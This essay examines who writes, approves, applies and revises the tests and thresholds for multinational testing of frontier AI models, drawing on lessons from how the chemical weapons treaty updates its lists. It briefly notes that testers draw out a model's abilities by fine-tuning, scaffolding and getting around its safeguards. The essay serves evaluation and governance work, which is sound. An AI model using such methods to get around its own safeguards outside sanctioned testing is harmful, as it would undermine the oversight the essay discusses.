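# Who Decides the Tests and Thresholds in Multinational AI Testing

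## What has to be decided, and by whom

In multinational AI testing, several states examine the most capable AI models ("frontier models") under common rules. The rules cover what testers measure, how they measure it, and what a company or government must do when a model scores above an agreed level. Someone has to write these rules, approve them, apply them, and replace them as models improve. One body could do all of this, or several could share the work.

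As of December 2026, there are statements and proposals, but no multinational body appears to have binding power to test frontier models. In September, leaders and ministers from about twenty countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026). They asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. These thresholds are levels of measured ability that trigger an agreed consequence. The signatories did not say who would set them. Neither the United States nor China had signed when the call was published, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

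On 9 November, nine governments, again without those two, and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models but created no body to run it, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish an intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

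### The choices inside one test

An evaluation is a fixed procedure for measuring what an AI model can do or tends to do. It specifies the tasks, the conditions under which the model attempts them, and how testers score the results. In a simple evaluation, testers ask the model a set of questions and count the correct answers. In a more complex one, they give it a computer and a goal and see how far it gets.

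The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, described its own choices at length in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay written before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Models have improved enormously since then, but testers still face much the same choices in roughly the same order. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks illustrates them.

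Someone first has to decide which risks to test for, because a risk left off the list goes untested. The institute chose misuse in chemistry, biology and cyber offence; effects on society; systems that act on their own; and the strength of developers' safeguards. It generally prioritised the greatest potential harm and areas where a government knows things that others don't. Another government could reasonably choose differently.

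The next decision is the threat scenario, which specifies who does the harm, with what skills, and by what route. A novice criminal who wants to damage a power grid needs different help from a trained team. For a novice, the institute wants the test prompts to reflect limited experience, and suggests taking them from recorded sessions with novices. Detailed scenarios often draw on secret information about attackers and their methods, so some members of a multinational body might have to vote on a test without seeing all the reasons for it.

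The next decision is which tasks to use. These are nearly always stand-ins, because testing large-scale harm directly would be dangerous. For cyber skills, the institute relied heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a hidden item in a target computer system. It found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how a model will do in the others. The mix of tasks therefore affects the overall score, even if every task is fair.

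Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. They can:

- rewrite the prompts and adjust the model's settings
- give it extra training on similar tasks (fine-tuning)
- get around its safeguards
- build software around it that supplies tools and lets it try again ("scaffolding")

The institute used all of these and still thought it was far from being able to claim that it could get as much out of the model as a well-motivated attacker might.

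Scoring is easy when the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Open-ended answers need a marking guide and a human expert or another language model to apply it. The institute also liked giving part marks for incomplete solutions, since these show how close a model is to a threshold before it crosses. But part marks raise scores, so models reach a 65% threshold written for all-or-nothing marking more easily, which makes it a stricter rule.

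The threshold comes late in this chain. The institute said it aimed to attach a set of evaluations to each capability threshold and to define in advance which results would count as above it. A result above the threshold then has to lead to a consequence, such as a pause in release, stronger safeguards, a report to governments or an emergency meeting. The institute thought the science was then too young for an independent test to certify a model as safe, which is an argument for modest consequences, or at least reversible ones.

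The last choice is which date or event will trigger a review. The institute listed several events that should prompt a new test, including a major update, a new tool such as web search, and an outside discovery that gets more ability out of an existing model. The test needs review as well as the model, because if nobody sets a date, a test designed for last year's models stays in force until there are enough votes to change it.

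### Same threshold, two verdicts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of states requires developers to add safeguards before releasing any model that solves at least 65 of 100 cyber tasks. Testers run a new model with light elicitation (a plain prompt and one attempt per task), and it scores 58%. They run it again with strong elicitation (ten attempts per task, with credit for any success), and it scores 71%. The company may release the model as it is under the light rules but must add safeguards first under the strong ones, so whoever sets the elicitation rules here decides the outcome without changing the 65% threshold.

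It takes very little to produce a gap like this. Say the model always solves 45 of the tasks, never solves 29, and has an even chance on each attempt at the remaining 26. Its expected score after *k* attempts is

45 + 26 × (1 − 0.5^*k*)

| Attempts per task | Expected score | Against a threshold of 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | below |
| 2 | 64.5% | below |
| 3 | 67.8% | above |
| 10 | 71.0% | above |

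The verdict changes when the number of attempts goes from two to three. A negotiator who gives way on the number of attempts, which may appear only in a footnote, could therefore concede more than by giving up two points on the threshold.

Whether ten attempts is the right number depends partly on the threat scenario. An intruder who can see at once whether a break-in has worked can retry with little effort, so counting any success is realistic. Someone following instructions in a laboratory may have materials for only one attempt and no way to tell a good answer from a bad one, in which case a single attempt is the better measure. People who disagree about the scenario will therefore disagree in good faith about the elicitation rule. Strong elicitation can also overstate what a model can do if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, which is why the institute kept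 separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

The states can write down only part of a test beforehand. The institute drew up its methods, scoring and elicitation protocols before it got access to a model, a practice it compared to preregistration in science. But it left the final prompts, set-up and settings out of the plan, because testers work these out while using the model. The people who run the test therefore keep some power over the result.

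The company also keeps some of the power to decide. The institute wanted a version of each model without the usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, access for fine-tuning, and enough time. In its scheme, a light automated test took a few days and the most thorough kind took several weeks. A developer can keep its model near the lower score by offering a short window and no fine-tuning, which gives it something close to a veto, though no rulebook grants one.

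### Seven powers over a rule

A decision right is a recognised power to do something to a rule. The different rights are easiest to see by following one change, from one attempt per task to three, through an imaginary testing body.

A member state proposes the change by putting it on the agenda. Some bodies could reserve this right for the secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general, and a government would then have to persuade an official before anybody else could consider its idea. A working group of professional testers drafts the text and has to settle details that the proposal leaves open. For example, "three attempts" doesn't specify whether the model may see its earlier failures, so the drafters will decide that in a subclause.

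The full conference of member states approves the draft. One or more members may hold a veto, the power to stop a change that everyone else wants. A member with a veto can keep the single-attempt rule in place for years but cannot use the veto to get another rule adopted.

Once the change is in force, the secretariat applies it by running the test and reporting a score. A company may then object that the testers examined an early version of its model, or that a score of 64.5 should not round up. Someone has to interpret the rule, perhaps a panel of jurists or the governing council, the smaller group of states that supervises the secretariat between conferences. Someone also has the right to revise the rule. The conference might keep the power to change the 65% threshold and let the council change the number of attempts every year.

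States commonly put the politically sensitive threshold in the main text of a treaty, where it is hard to change, and the test methods in a technical annex, an attachment that is often easier to amend. That split may look prudent, but in the example above the number of attempts decides the outcome, and it is in the annex. A government that guards the threshold but sends nobody to the working group on methods leaves that number to others.

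### How groups of states say yes

The right to approve usually belongs to a group, and a group needs a rule for turning its members' views into a decision. The table lists six rules that cover most of the possibilities, and its last column applies each one to an invented vote. In that vote, ten states consider moving from one attempt to three. Seven are in favour, and the only three with frontier AI companies are against. Where votes are weighted, each of those three has 20% of the total and the other seven share 40%.

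| Rule | What it takes to adopt a change | Real example | Invented vote, 7 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member formally objects | NATO's governing council | Fails |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes cast | UN General Assembly on ordinary questions | Passes |
| Qualified majority | A higher fixed share, here two-thirds | UN General Assembly on important questions | Passes |
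| Weighted vote | More than half of votes that count in proportion to some quantity, such as money or tonnage | International Monetary Fund, where votes rise with a member's financial quota | Fails, with 40% |
| Concurrent majority | A majority in each of two or more groups | Swiss constitutional amendments, which need a majority of voters and of cantons | Fails among the three |
| Delegation to a secretariat | A decision by the director-general or staff, within limits that the states have set | The head of the World Health Organization declares international health emergencies | No vote; the director-general decides |

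Raising the qualified majority to three-quarters would make the seven lose under that rule as well, since 70% falls short. The weighted vote and the concurrent majority both protect the three states with companies, but the concurrent majority protects them more, because the seven need to win over two of them instead of one.

Under consensus, unlike unanimity, a state that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent, which can be politically easier at home than voting yes. But any of the ten states can also block a proposal, even a state with no AI industry to protect.

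### Who should write the tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 14 January 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most direct treatment of who should write an evaluation. It compares four ways of getting one written.

A national AI safety institute can write the test alone. It can then keep secrets, use classified information and stay independent of the AI companies, but this is expensive and doesn't help an outside testing profession grow. The institute can also write the test jointly with contractors, which brings in expertise but adds coordination work. It can pay academics or testing organisations to develop tests independently (companies can fund this as well), which brings variety and replication but gives the institute less control over quality. Finally, the AI companies can write the test themselves. They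 have the skills and the models, but also an obvious interest in a test that their own products pass.

Thurnherr and colleagues offer criteria for choosing among these. The abstract says there are nine, but the numbered lists in the text contain eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the test is, and whether the developer has an incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model the developer needs, what the work costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works.

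Decision-makers apply the criteria in two steps. They ask who could develop a given test, and then who among those should, considering speed, independence, and whether anyone would notice if the test turned out badly. For a test that uses deep access to a model to check whether it gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, this process favors public institutes working in-house. For a study of whether a model helps people with unclassified biological information, it favors funding several outside groups, and possibly requiring companies to write tests that others can verify.

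The framework is meant to guide thinking, and its proponents say it is too coarse to work as an algorithm. They let urgency override other concerns when harm is near and no adequate test exists, but otherwise they give the criteria no weights. If expertise and access favor the company and incentives favor the government, readers must decide for themselves which matters more. The evidence behind the framework is also indirect. It relies on an earlier comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries, where public bodies tended to be more involved when risks were high and information was sensitive. Neither work measured whether one kind of author produces better AI tests than another.

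The memo's most useful point for a multinational body is that developing a test and conducting it can be hard to separate. Some tests work on any model, so their developers never need to see the model being tested. But in manual elicitation, the tester tries a prompt, looks at what the model does, adjusts and tries again, so developing the method takes about as much access as running it. Interpretation is also hard to separate, because anyone interpreting the score needs to know how the test was developed.

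Because of this, rights can't be divided as neatly as they are in the hypothetical body above. A treaty can have one committee draft the rules and another apply them, but the committee drafting the elicitation rules will want access to the model, and the staff who have access will end up writing some of the rules.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards authority rather than wait for governments to assign the drafting work, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would be modeled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. By the Oxford criteria, such an authority would do well on expertise and access but badly on incentives unless a public body could check its tests.

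### When the governments are rivals

In their one paragraph on international coordination, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier companies might specialise in the tests that need deep access, and that it might be desirable for them to develop and run highly critical evaluations for other countries' institutes. This is a sensible division of labour between allies, and the British institute had already begun to set up joint testing with its American counterpart. If the countries were rivals, however, one government would be accepting the results of tests that the other government's officials wrote, ran and scored.

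The criteria begin to conflict at that point. Tests go to governments because companies have a stake in the result, but a government whose companies lead the field also has a stake, in revenue, military uses and keeping its lead. Tests that need classified information go to governments too, and a rival government cannot verify tasks it is not allowed to read. Showing it the tasks may be worse, since a good test of the steps toward building a weapon describes some of those steps. Deep access has the same problem, because neither a company nor its government would want to give a competitor's inspectors the model without refusals that the British institute asked for.

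The invented numbers illustrate how the bargaining would go. Country A has the model that scores 58% under light elicitation and 71% under strong. Country B's best model scores 45% and 55%. With the threshold at 65%, strong elicitation holds back A's model but not B's. A will therefore argue for one attempt per task and B for ten, each with respectable scientific reasons. If B has taken the lead a year later, they may well swap positions. The two-step sort doesn't help here, because it is a method for choosing who writes a test and seems to assume that a single public authority, with a single public interest, makes that choice. It has no procedure for approval, veto or dispute between states.

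The United States and China have so far agreed on much less, a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue scheduled for November 2026, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could verify each other's AI commitments. Verification can raise each side's confidence that the other is keeping a promise. If the promise concerns what a model can do, the two sides must first agree on a test, including the number of attempts.

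## Adding a nerve agent to the chemical weapons schedules

Rival governments have agreed on a shared technical list at least once during a bitter dispute. In November 2019, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added a group of nerve agents to the list of chemicals that international inspectors watch most closely. At the time, Britain and its allies were accusing Russia of using one of those agents to try to kill a former spy in England. Russia denied it, but both sides supported the change.

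The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the treaty. Its member states, 193 of them in 2019, normally meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties. An Executive Council of 41 elected members supervises the work between meetings, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors.

### What a listing changes

An annex to the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The drafters chose the chemicals by their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with a military history and little civilian use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, and a few ingredients used in the last stage of making them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some commercial use, and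 Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

States have the strictest duties for Schedule 1 chemicals, and none of these duties apply to an unlisted nerve agent. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state may work with Schedule 1 chemicals at only a few kinds of site: one small production facility, one facility for research into protection, and others for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. It must give the OPCW the location and a technical description of each site, at least 180 days before a new one opens. It must also sign an agreement on how the sites will be inspected, and accept the inspections. Every year it must report what it did with the chemicals and what it plans to do next, and it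 must notify the OPCW before sending any to another country.

The treaty has no explicit rule for a laboratory that is already working with a chemical when states add it to the list. On a strict reading, the requirement to give 180 days' notice of changes at a site might have forced some declared laboratories to stop work and wait. The Secretariat decided in a staff note to accept notification by 2 October 2020 and let the work continue. Because it applies the rule, it could quietly settle a question the treaty had not explicitly addressed.

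### The ban behind the list

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans members from ever developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. Article II defines those weapons by purpose, a test lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty permits, such as medicine, industry or protection, and holds it in types and amounts consistent with that purpose. The schedules only identify chemicals for verification and, in the words of the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

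The 2018 poisoning was a use of a chemical weapon even though the poison was on no schedule. An out-of-date list weakens verification, but it does not make a missing chemical legal to use as a weapon. Members must still declare any stock they hold as a weapon, because Article III covers all chemical weapons, listed or not. But a laboratory that works with the missing chemical for a permitted purpose, such as research into protection, does not have to file Schedule 1 reports or undergo the inspections that go with them.

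An AI threshold can matter more than a chemical schedule does. In the previous section's invented treaty, a developer owes extra safeguards only if its model solves 65 of 100 cyber tasks. If the tasks are out of date and a dangerous model scores 50, the developer has broken no rule. States could copy the chemical arrangement by adding a general duty, such as a duty not to release a model that the developer knows would seriously help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Inspectors would then use the test to choose which developers to visit, and an outdated test would do less harm.

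A general duty is harder to apply than a list because someone has to judge purpose or knowledge. But Alexander Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, stresses the limits of using lists to implement a general ban. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until the end of 2019, wanted member states to reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion as well as add chemicals to the schedules.

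### The short procedure, step by step

The ordinary way to amend the treaty is very hard. A third of the members must first support considering the proposal. At a special amendment conference, a majority of all members (at least 97 of 193) must then vote yes, and nobody may vote no. Every state that voted yes must then ratify the amendment.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* offer a shorter route for changes to the annexes:

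1. A member state sends the text of the change to the Director-General, who passes it to all members and the Council.
2. Within 60 days of receiving it, the Director-General evaluates what the change would do to the treaty and its operation, and sends the evaluation to everyone.
3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Council recommends that members adopt or reject the change. It must also consider whether the change qualifies for the short route.
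4. Members then have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If nobody does, it stands.
5. If even one member objects, the Conference decides at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies members of an approved change, and it binds all of them 180 days later. The Council can recommend a different delay, or the Conference can set one.

No government has to ratify the change, and no member can opt out of it. The fourth step is a form of tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. An objection is much weaker than a veto, because it only moves the decision to a body that can vote. One state can also object to a rejection, which brings the defeated proposal back.

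If everyone uses the full time allowed and nobody objects, the process takes about 360 days. Only the 90 days for objections are fixed, because the Director-General and the Council can act before their deadlines and states can shorten the final delay. A change that nobody opposed could probably take effect in four or five months.

The short route is open only to changes of an administrative or technical nature. The drafters sent every change to the chemicals list this way, however political, which avoided arguments over whether a particular change qualified. They excluded other parts of the annexes from the route altogether, mainly general rules on confidential information, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections, and challenge inspections, which one member can demand on another's territory. States were evidently more willing to let a committee revise the chemicals list than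 the rules for foreign inspectors' access to military bases. They would probably be similarly reluctant to let a committee revise an AI treaty's rules for access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

For the remaining annex rules, the Council first gives its opinion on whether a proposed change counts as "technical". If a member objects, the Conference decides that question along with the proposal itself, by the same majority. Two-thirds of the states voting could therefore treat a fairly political change as a technical one.

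### Counting the votes

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member of the Council and the Conference one vote, but the two bodies count votes differently. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, for a decision of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. The Conference is supposed to seek consensus. If it fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, and abstentions are not counted.

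Neither money nor industrial size gives a state extra votes, but industry affects who sits on the Council. Each region has a quota of seats, and 16 of the 41 normally go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. A recommendation needs a two-thirds majority, which 14 members can block. The 16 could therefore stop a recommendation if they acted together, but the Conference could still overrule them.

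A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, or 31 members, vote to stop it, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. Members who oppose an inspection therefore need 31 votes, whereas under the ordinary rule they would need only 14 to prevent a decision. A body that tests AI models could use a similar rule when one member wants a test and another resists it.

| Route | What adopts the change | What a single opponent can do | When it takes effect |
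|---|---|---|---|
| Full amendment | Yes votes from a majority of all members, no votes against, then ratification by all who voted yes | Stop it | 30 days after the last of those ratifications |
| Short procedure for annexes | No objection within 90 days to the Council's recommendation; otherwise a Conference decision | Delay it until the next Conference | Normally 180 days after notification |
| Ordinary Conference decision | Consensus, or two-thirds of members present and voting | Force a vote | As the decision provides |

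### Two proposals and one gavel

Novichok is the popular name for a class of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. Descriptions of them were published years before 2018, and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, examined them in 2011. According to Kelle, the published chemical structures were inconsistent and nobody could verify which were real. If any government had better evidence, it apparently did not give it to the board, and the schedules did not change.

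On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Britain told the Council that Russia was very likely implicated, and Russia called the accusation unfounded. An OPCW team took its own samples, and laboratories working for the organisation confirmed the chemical that Britain had identified. On 30 June the same chemical poisoned people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them died.

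Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules at a Council meeting on 4 April. Two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General prepare a draft. But under the treaty only member states can propose a change, and Kelle writes that the governments calling for a draft had not fully appreciated this. Six months later, on 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a formal proposal to add two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Each family was defined by a general formula covering many variants, so a small change to a molecule would not be enough to keep it off the list.

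The Council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019, exactly 90 days after its submission. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus, meaning that it did not block the recommendation but made clear that it did not share it. Russia had already submitted its own proposal on 29 November, with five groups of chemicals in a single package. Both proposals covered the Salisbury poison. The Council voted down Russia's package on 25 February, largely because the Secretariat had found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

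Russia objected to the first proposal on 9 April, shortly before the objection period ended. Burundi objected the same day to the defeat of Russia's package. These two objections sent both proposals to the Conference.

Burundi's objection depended on a generous reading of the treaty. Article XV covers Council recommendations to adopt or reject a proposal, but not a Council vote that fails to pass one. In the eventual decision on Russia's proposal, OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the Conference avoided the question by referring to the "outcome" of the Council meeting and to an objection to the note reporting it. Negotiators drafting an AI treaty on this model should specify what happens after such a vote, since a divided council is likely to produce one.

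The four governments that had made proposals held talks with the Secretariat over the summer. Russia wanted to merge the proposals into one amendment, but the four could not agree on that. On 24 September Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal. According to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, this let many states support both proposals.

The Conference adopted both proposals together on 27 November, and no delegation asked to speak. The proceedings lasted a few seconds and ended in spontaneous applause, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a daily account by an observer for a network of non-governmental groups. The Secretariat then combined the texts into four new entries. Russia's first two groups became named examples within the Western states' two families, and its other two got their own entries.

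### Where the 600 days went

The joint proposal took 600 days to become binding. The date of the objection comes from Kelle. The other dates come from OPCW documents, including the decision that adopted the proposal, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

| Step | Finished on | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General evaluates the proposal of 16 October 2018 | 14 December 2018 | 59 | 59 |
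| Council recommends adoption | 14 January 2019 | 31 | 90 |
| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 85 | 175 |
| Conference meets and adopts | 27 November 2019 | 232 | 407 |
| Director-General notifies members | 10 December 2019 | 13 | 420 |
| Change enters into force | 7 June 2020 | 180 | 600 |

The technical evaluation took a tenth of the total time, while waiting for the Conference and then for entry into force took more than two-thirds. If nobody had objected, the change could have become binding around 11 October 2019, so the objection delayed it by about 240 days.

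Not all of that time was wasted, since the states worked out the bargain during those months. They might also have been able to meet sooner. The treaty sends a contested proposal to the Conference's "next session" without specifying a regular one, and a third of the members can require a special session within 30 days. The states had held a special session on another matter in June 2018. They also did not use their power to shorten the last 180 days, though laboratories and governments needed some time to prepare.

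The change took effect less uniformly than the treaty implies. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) records it as in force for Canada, one of the three sponsors, only from 5 February 2021. The OPCW had reminded members that they would need to review their national laws.

The 600 days also leave out the 226 days between the Salisbury attack and the proposal. The list did not cover the nerve agent until 826 days after the attack. A frontier AI test that took that long to change would be measuring models that most developers had stopped selling.

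### One change in 23 years

The addition is good evidence that rivals can update a shared list. The governments were accusing each other of murder and fabrication, but they still produced a text that bound them all.

The voting rule probably helped, because Russia could delay the joint proposal by itself but needed a third of the votes to defeat it. The Council had already recommended the proposal without open opposition, and Russia was losing on other matters that week by wide margins. Under strict consensus, Russia could have held out for its fifth group indefinitely. The Secretariat's evaluation also helped, because Russia could give up that group on technical grounds without conceding anything about Salisbury. Neither the schedules nor the OPCW's supporting documents call the new chemicals novichoks, which spared Russia further embarrassment.

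But countries gave up little by agreeing. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, so no country lost a profitable product. The two sides also agreed on the most important item, the Salisbury poison, and were arguing about what else to add. With AI, a government whose company has the leading model may lose money and military advantage when a test gets stricter. The novichok case is weak evidence of whether such a government would accept that loss.

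The timing is even less encouraging. The schedules had not changed since April 1997, and states proposed a change only after a poisoning. As of December 2026, the November 2019 package appears to be the only change states have made to them.

The new list also soon fell behind. In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. OPCW tests found a nerve agent that combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals but was on no schedule. Even listing chemicals by family had left a gap, and Kelle takes the case as a sign that a list can do little alone. In 2026 Britain and four other European states concluded that Navalny had been poisoned in custody with a toxin called epibatidine, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Epibatidine is not among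 the Schedule 1 chemicals in the 2019 text either. The general ban would still cover both poisonings. An AI treaty without a general duty would leave such gaps open while its members waited for someone to propose a new test.

### Deciding by majority instead

The OPCW can also act without consensus. At the special session of June 2018, Western governments and their supporters wanted the Secretariat to identify who had used chemical weapons. Its fact-finding missions had established only whether the weapons had been used. Russia, Syria and Iran firmly opposed the measure, but the Conference passed it by 82 votes to 24.

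With 106 votes cast, the decision needed 71 and received 82. Russia argued that 111 of the 193 members had not supported it, as Orakhelashvili (2020) recounts. This counts every absence and abstention as opposition, which the treaty's rule for the Conference does not do. Nigeria raised a more serious objection at the 2019 Conference, suggesting that states should have amended the treaty. A single vote against a full amendment would have defeated it, so the choice to use an ordinary decision instead determined the result. Supporters answered that the Conference had used powers already in the treaty's text.

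Opponents of the 2018 decision continued to resist it and call it illegitimate. In 2019 Syria refused a visa to the coordinator of the new investigation team. The Council approved the 2020 budget, which included money for the team, by 30 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, only two more than the 28 votes needed. The Conference passed it by 106 to 19 with 17 abstentions, the day after it had applauded the new nerve agent listings.

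By June 2019 the investigators had picked nine incidents in Syria to examine, and by October ten states and the European Union had provided €1.3 million in voluntary funding. The majority got its investigation but could not make Syria cooperate. The OPCW later suspended Syria's voting rights and restored them only in July 2026, citing a significant change in circumstances, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

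Investigators of a chemical attack can sometimes work from outside the country, using samples, witnesses and video, but testers of an AI model need access to the model itself. If the model's home government loses a vote on a new test and then withholds the model, the testers may have very little to work with.

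## Who sets the laboratory tests for chemical weapons

Adding a chemical to a schedule achieves little if inspectors cannot detect it. They need instruments, reference measurements to compare their results with, and laboratories they can trust with difficult samples. OPCW members have a separate procedure for each, and none of the procedures requires changing the treaty.

### Eleven years for a roll of duct tape

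Inspectors bring equipment from an approved list, and the host state may turn away anything that doesn't match it. The Conference adopted the first list in May 1997. In April 2008 a review conference asked the Secretariat to update the specifications. The Secretariat took advice from the Scientific Advisory Board, sent a draft to the Council in March 2010, and corrected it after governments commented. The Council recommended the new list in October, and the Conference adopted it on 30 November as the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010). The update took 31 months, although the review conference had stressed that members should be able to adjust the list promptly.

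The list runs from laboratory instruments to tape measures. It also includes a sun hat, a miner's lamp and duct tape, which inspectors need to seal their protective suits. The organisation's staff had first submitted these three items in April 1999, and members had never approved them. The sun hat was probably delayed because it was in a package with something else or because nobody treated it as urgent, rather than because a government objected to it.

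Member states have delegated some smaller decisions to the Secretariat. Under the OPCW's *Procedures for Revising the Technical Specifications for Approved Equipment* (2003), the Director-General drafts a revised specification, governments have 60 days to comment, and the Council approves it. The Secretariat can then buy any product that meets the specification and is commercially available to member states. In April 2026 the OPCW notified members that it would start using some newly bought items in 30 days, under the specifications from 2010. Replacing an instrument with a newer version can therefore take a month, while approval for a new kind of item has taken years.

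An AI testing body could divide decisions in the same way. Staff might update the software around a model on their own, while a new kind of elicitation, such as fine-tuning, would need the council's approval. Governments would probably argue about which changes need approval.

Even after an instrument is approved, a host state may restrict its use for safety or to protect confidential information, and may refuse any item that its officials had no chance to study beforehand. Under the general requirements, analytical equipment must also be able to suppress any sign or record of chemicals unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must be able to demonstrate this when they enter the country.

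### A library of chemical fingerprints

The main instrument for on-site analysis separates a sample into its components and breaks each one into charged fragments. An inspector can identify a chemical from the pattern of fragments, called a mass spectrum, only by comparing it with a known one. The OPCW Central Analytical Database holds these reference spectra, along with two other kinds of spectrum and a measure of how long each chemical takes to pass through the separating column.

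In May 1997 the Conference adopted the first contents and asked for a procedure in which the Council would recommend additions and the Conference would adopt them, according to the OPCW (1997). By December, members had settled on a shorter route that ends at the Council:

1. A Validation Group of experts checks the data. National authorities nominate its members, who do not have to work for a designated laboratory.
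2. The Group sends the data it accepts to the Director-General, with a reason for including each unscheduled chemical.
3. The Director-General forwards the list to the Council. Any government can ask for copies of the data and raise concerns.
4. The Council approves the list. It also decides on removals from the database.

The OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-scheduled Chemicals* (2025) shows how long approval took when no government raised a concern. The Validation Group finished its work at two meetings, in September 2024 and April 2025. The Council approved the combined list on 8 July 2025, 292 days after the September meeting and 89 days after the April meeting.

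Governments also want to know that the data on an inspector's laptop match what the Council approved. Under a 2001 OPCW procedure, the chairman of the Validation Group and the expert responsible for each technique sign for the contents of every new version of the database. A quality manager from a different unit then certifies it. Staff extract a smaller database for use on site, and the head of the OPCW laboratory and the quality manager sign for that too. The quality manager comes from a different unit because the Dutch accreditation of the laboratory and database does not allow one unit to both sign for the contents and certify them.

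### Chemicals outside the schedules

A nerve agent breaks down after its release, and the chemicals it leaves behind may be the only evidence of it. Many of these chemicals are not listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and the novichok agents were not listed until 2020. A database limited to scheduled chemicals can therefore miss a new weapon or the remains of a known one.

According to the OPCW's description of its sampling procedure, inspectors can also compare results with large general libraries of spectra, unless the instrument is running in "restricted" mode. In that mode, an inspector could measure a chemical clearly but have no approved way to identify it. The OPCW (2008) reports that inspectors used both "open" and "blinded" modes during the first 13 industrial inspections with sampling, between September 2006 and March 2008, and found no undeclared scheduled chemicals.

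States have been wary of unscheduled chemicals from the beginning. In 1997 they admitted data on seven ordinary test chemicals, including the insecticide malathion, to the database, but only for checking that instruments worked. In 2001 they had still not agreed on the database's scope. In early 2004, delegations were divided over adding more compounds and India opposed any expansion, according to an American embassy cable in the WikiLeaks collection.

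The most likely reason for such resistance is commercial secrecy, which also explains the requirement to suppress unrelated findings. An inspector with a complete library could learn what a factory makes and which ingredients it uses. Like India, the United States wanted limits. Its rules restrict the analysis of a sample from a chemical plant to checking for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless the inspectors and the plant agree otherwise. A government hiding a weapons programme would also want a short library, and it could give the same commercial reason.

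The scientific advice was the opposite. According to a paper for the treaty's third review conference, quoted in an OPCW presentation, the Secretariat "needs to have analytical data on relevant unscheduled chemicals". By then the database covered more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals.

Members reached a compromise in 2017. A draft from May, the OPCW's *Lists of New Validated Data of Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2017), covered more than 100 impurities and breakdown products of the nerve agent family that includes VX. It made the use of such data in an inspection "subject to negotiation" between the inspectors and the host state. The Council was due to consider the draft in July but took its decision in October. According to its later decisions, the October decision made use of the data subject to the host's *agreement*, which gives the host a veto instead of a position that inspectors could try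 to negotiate. Members probably would not have let the data into the database without this firmer wording.

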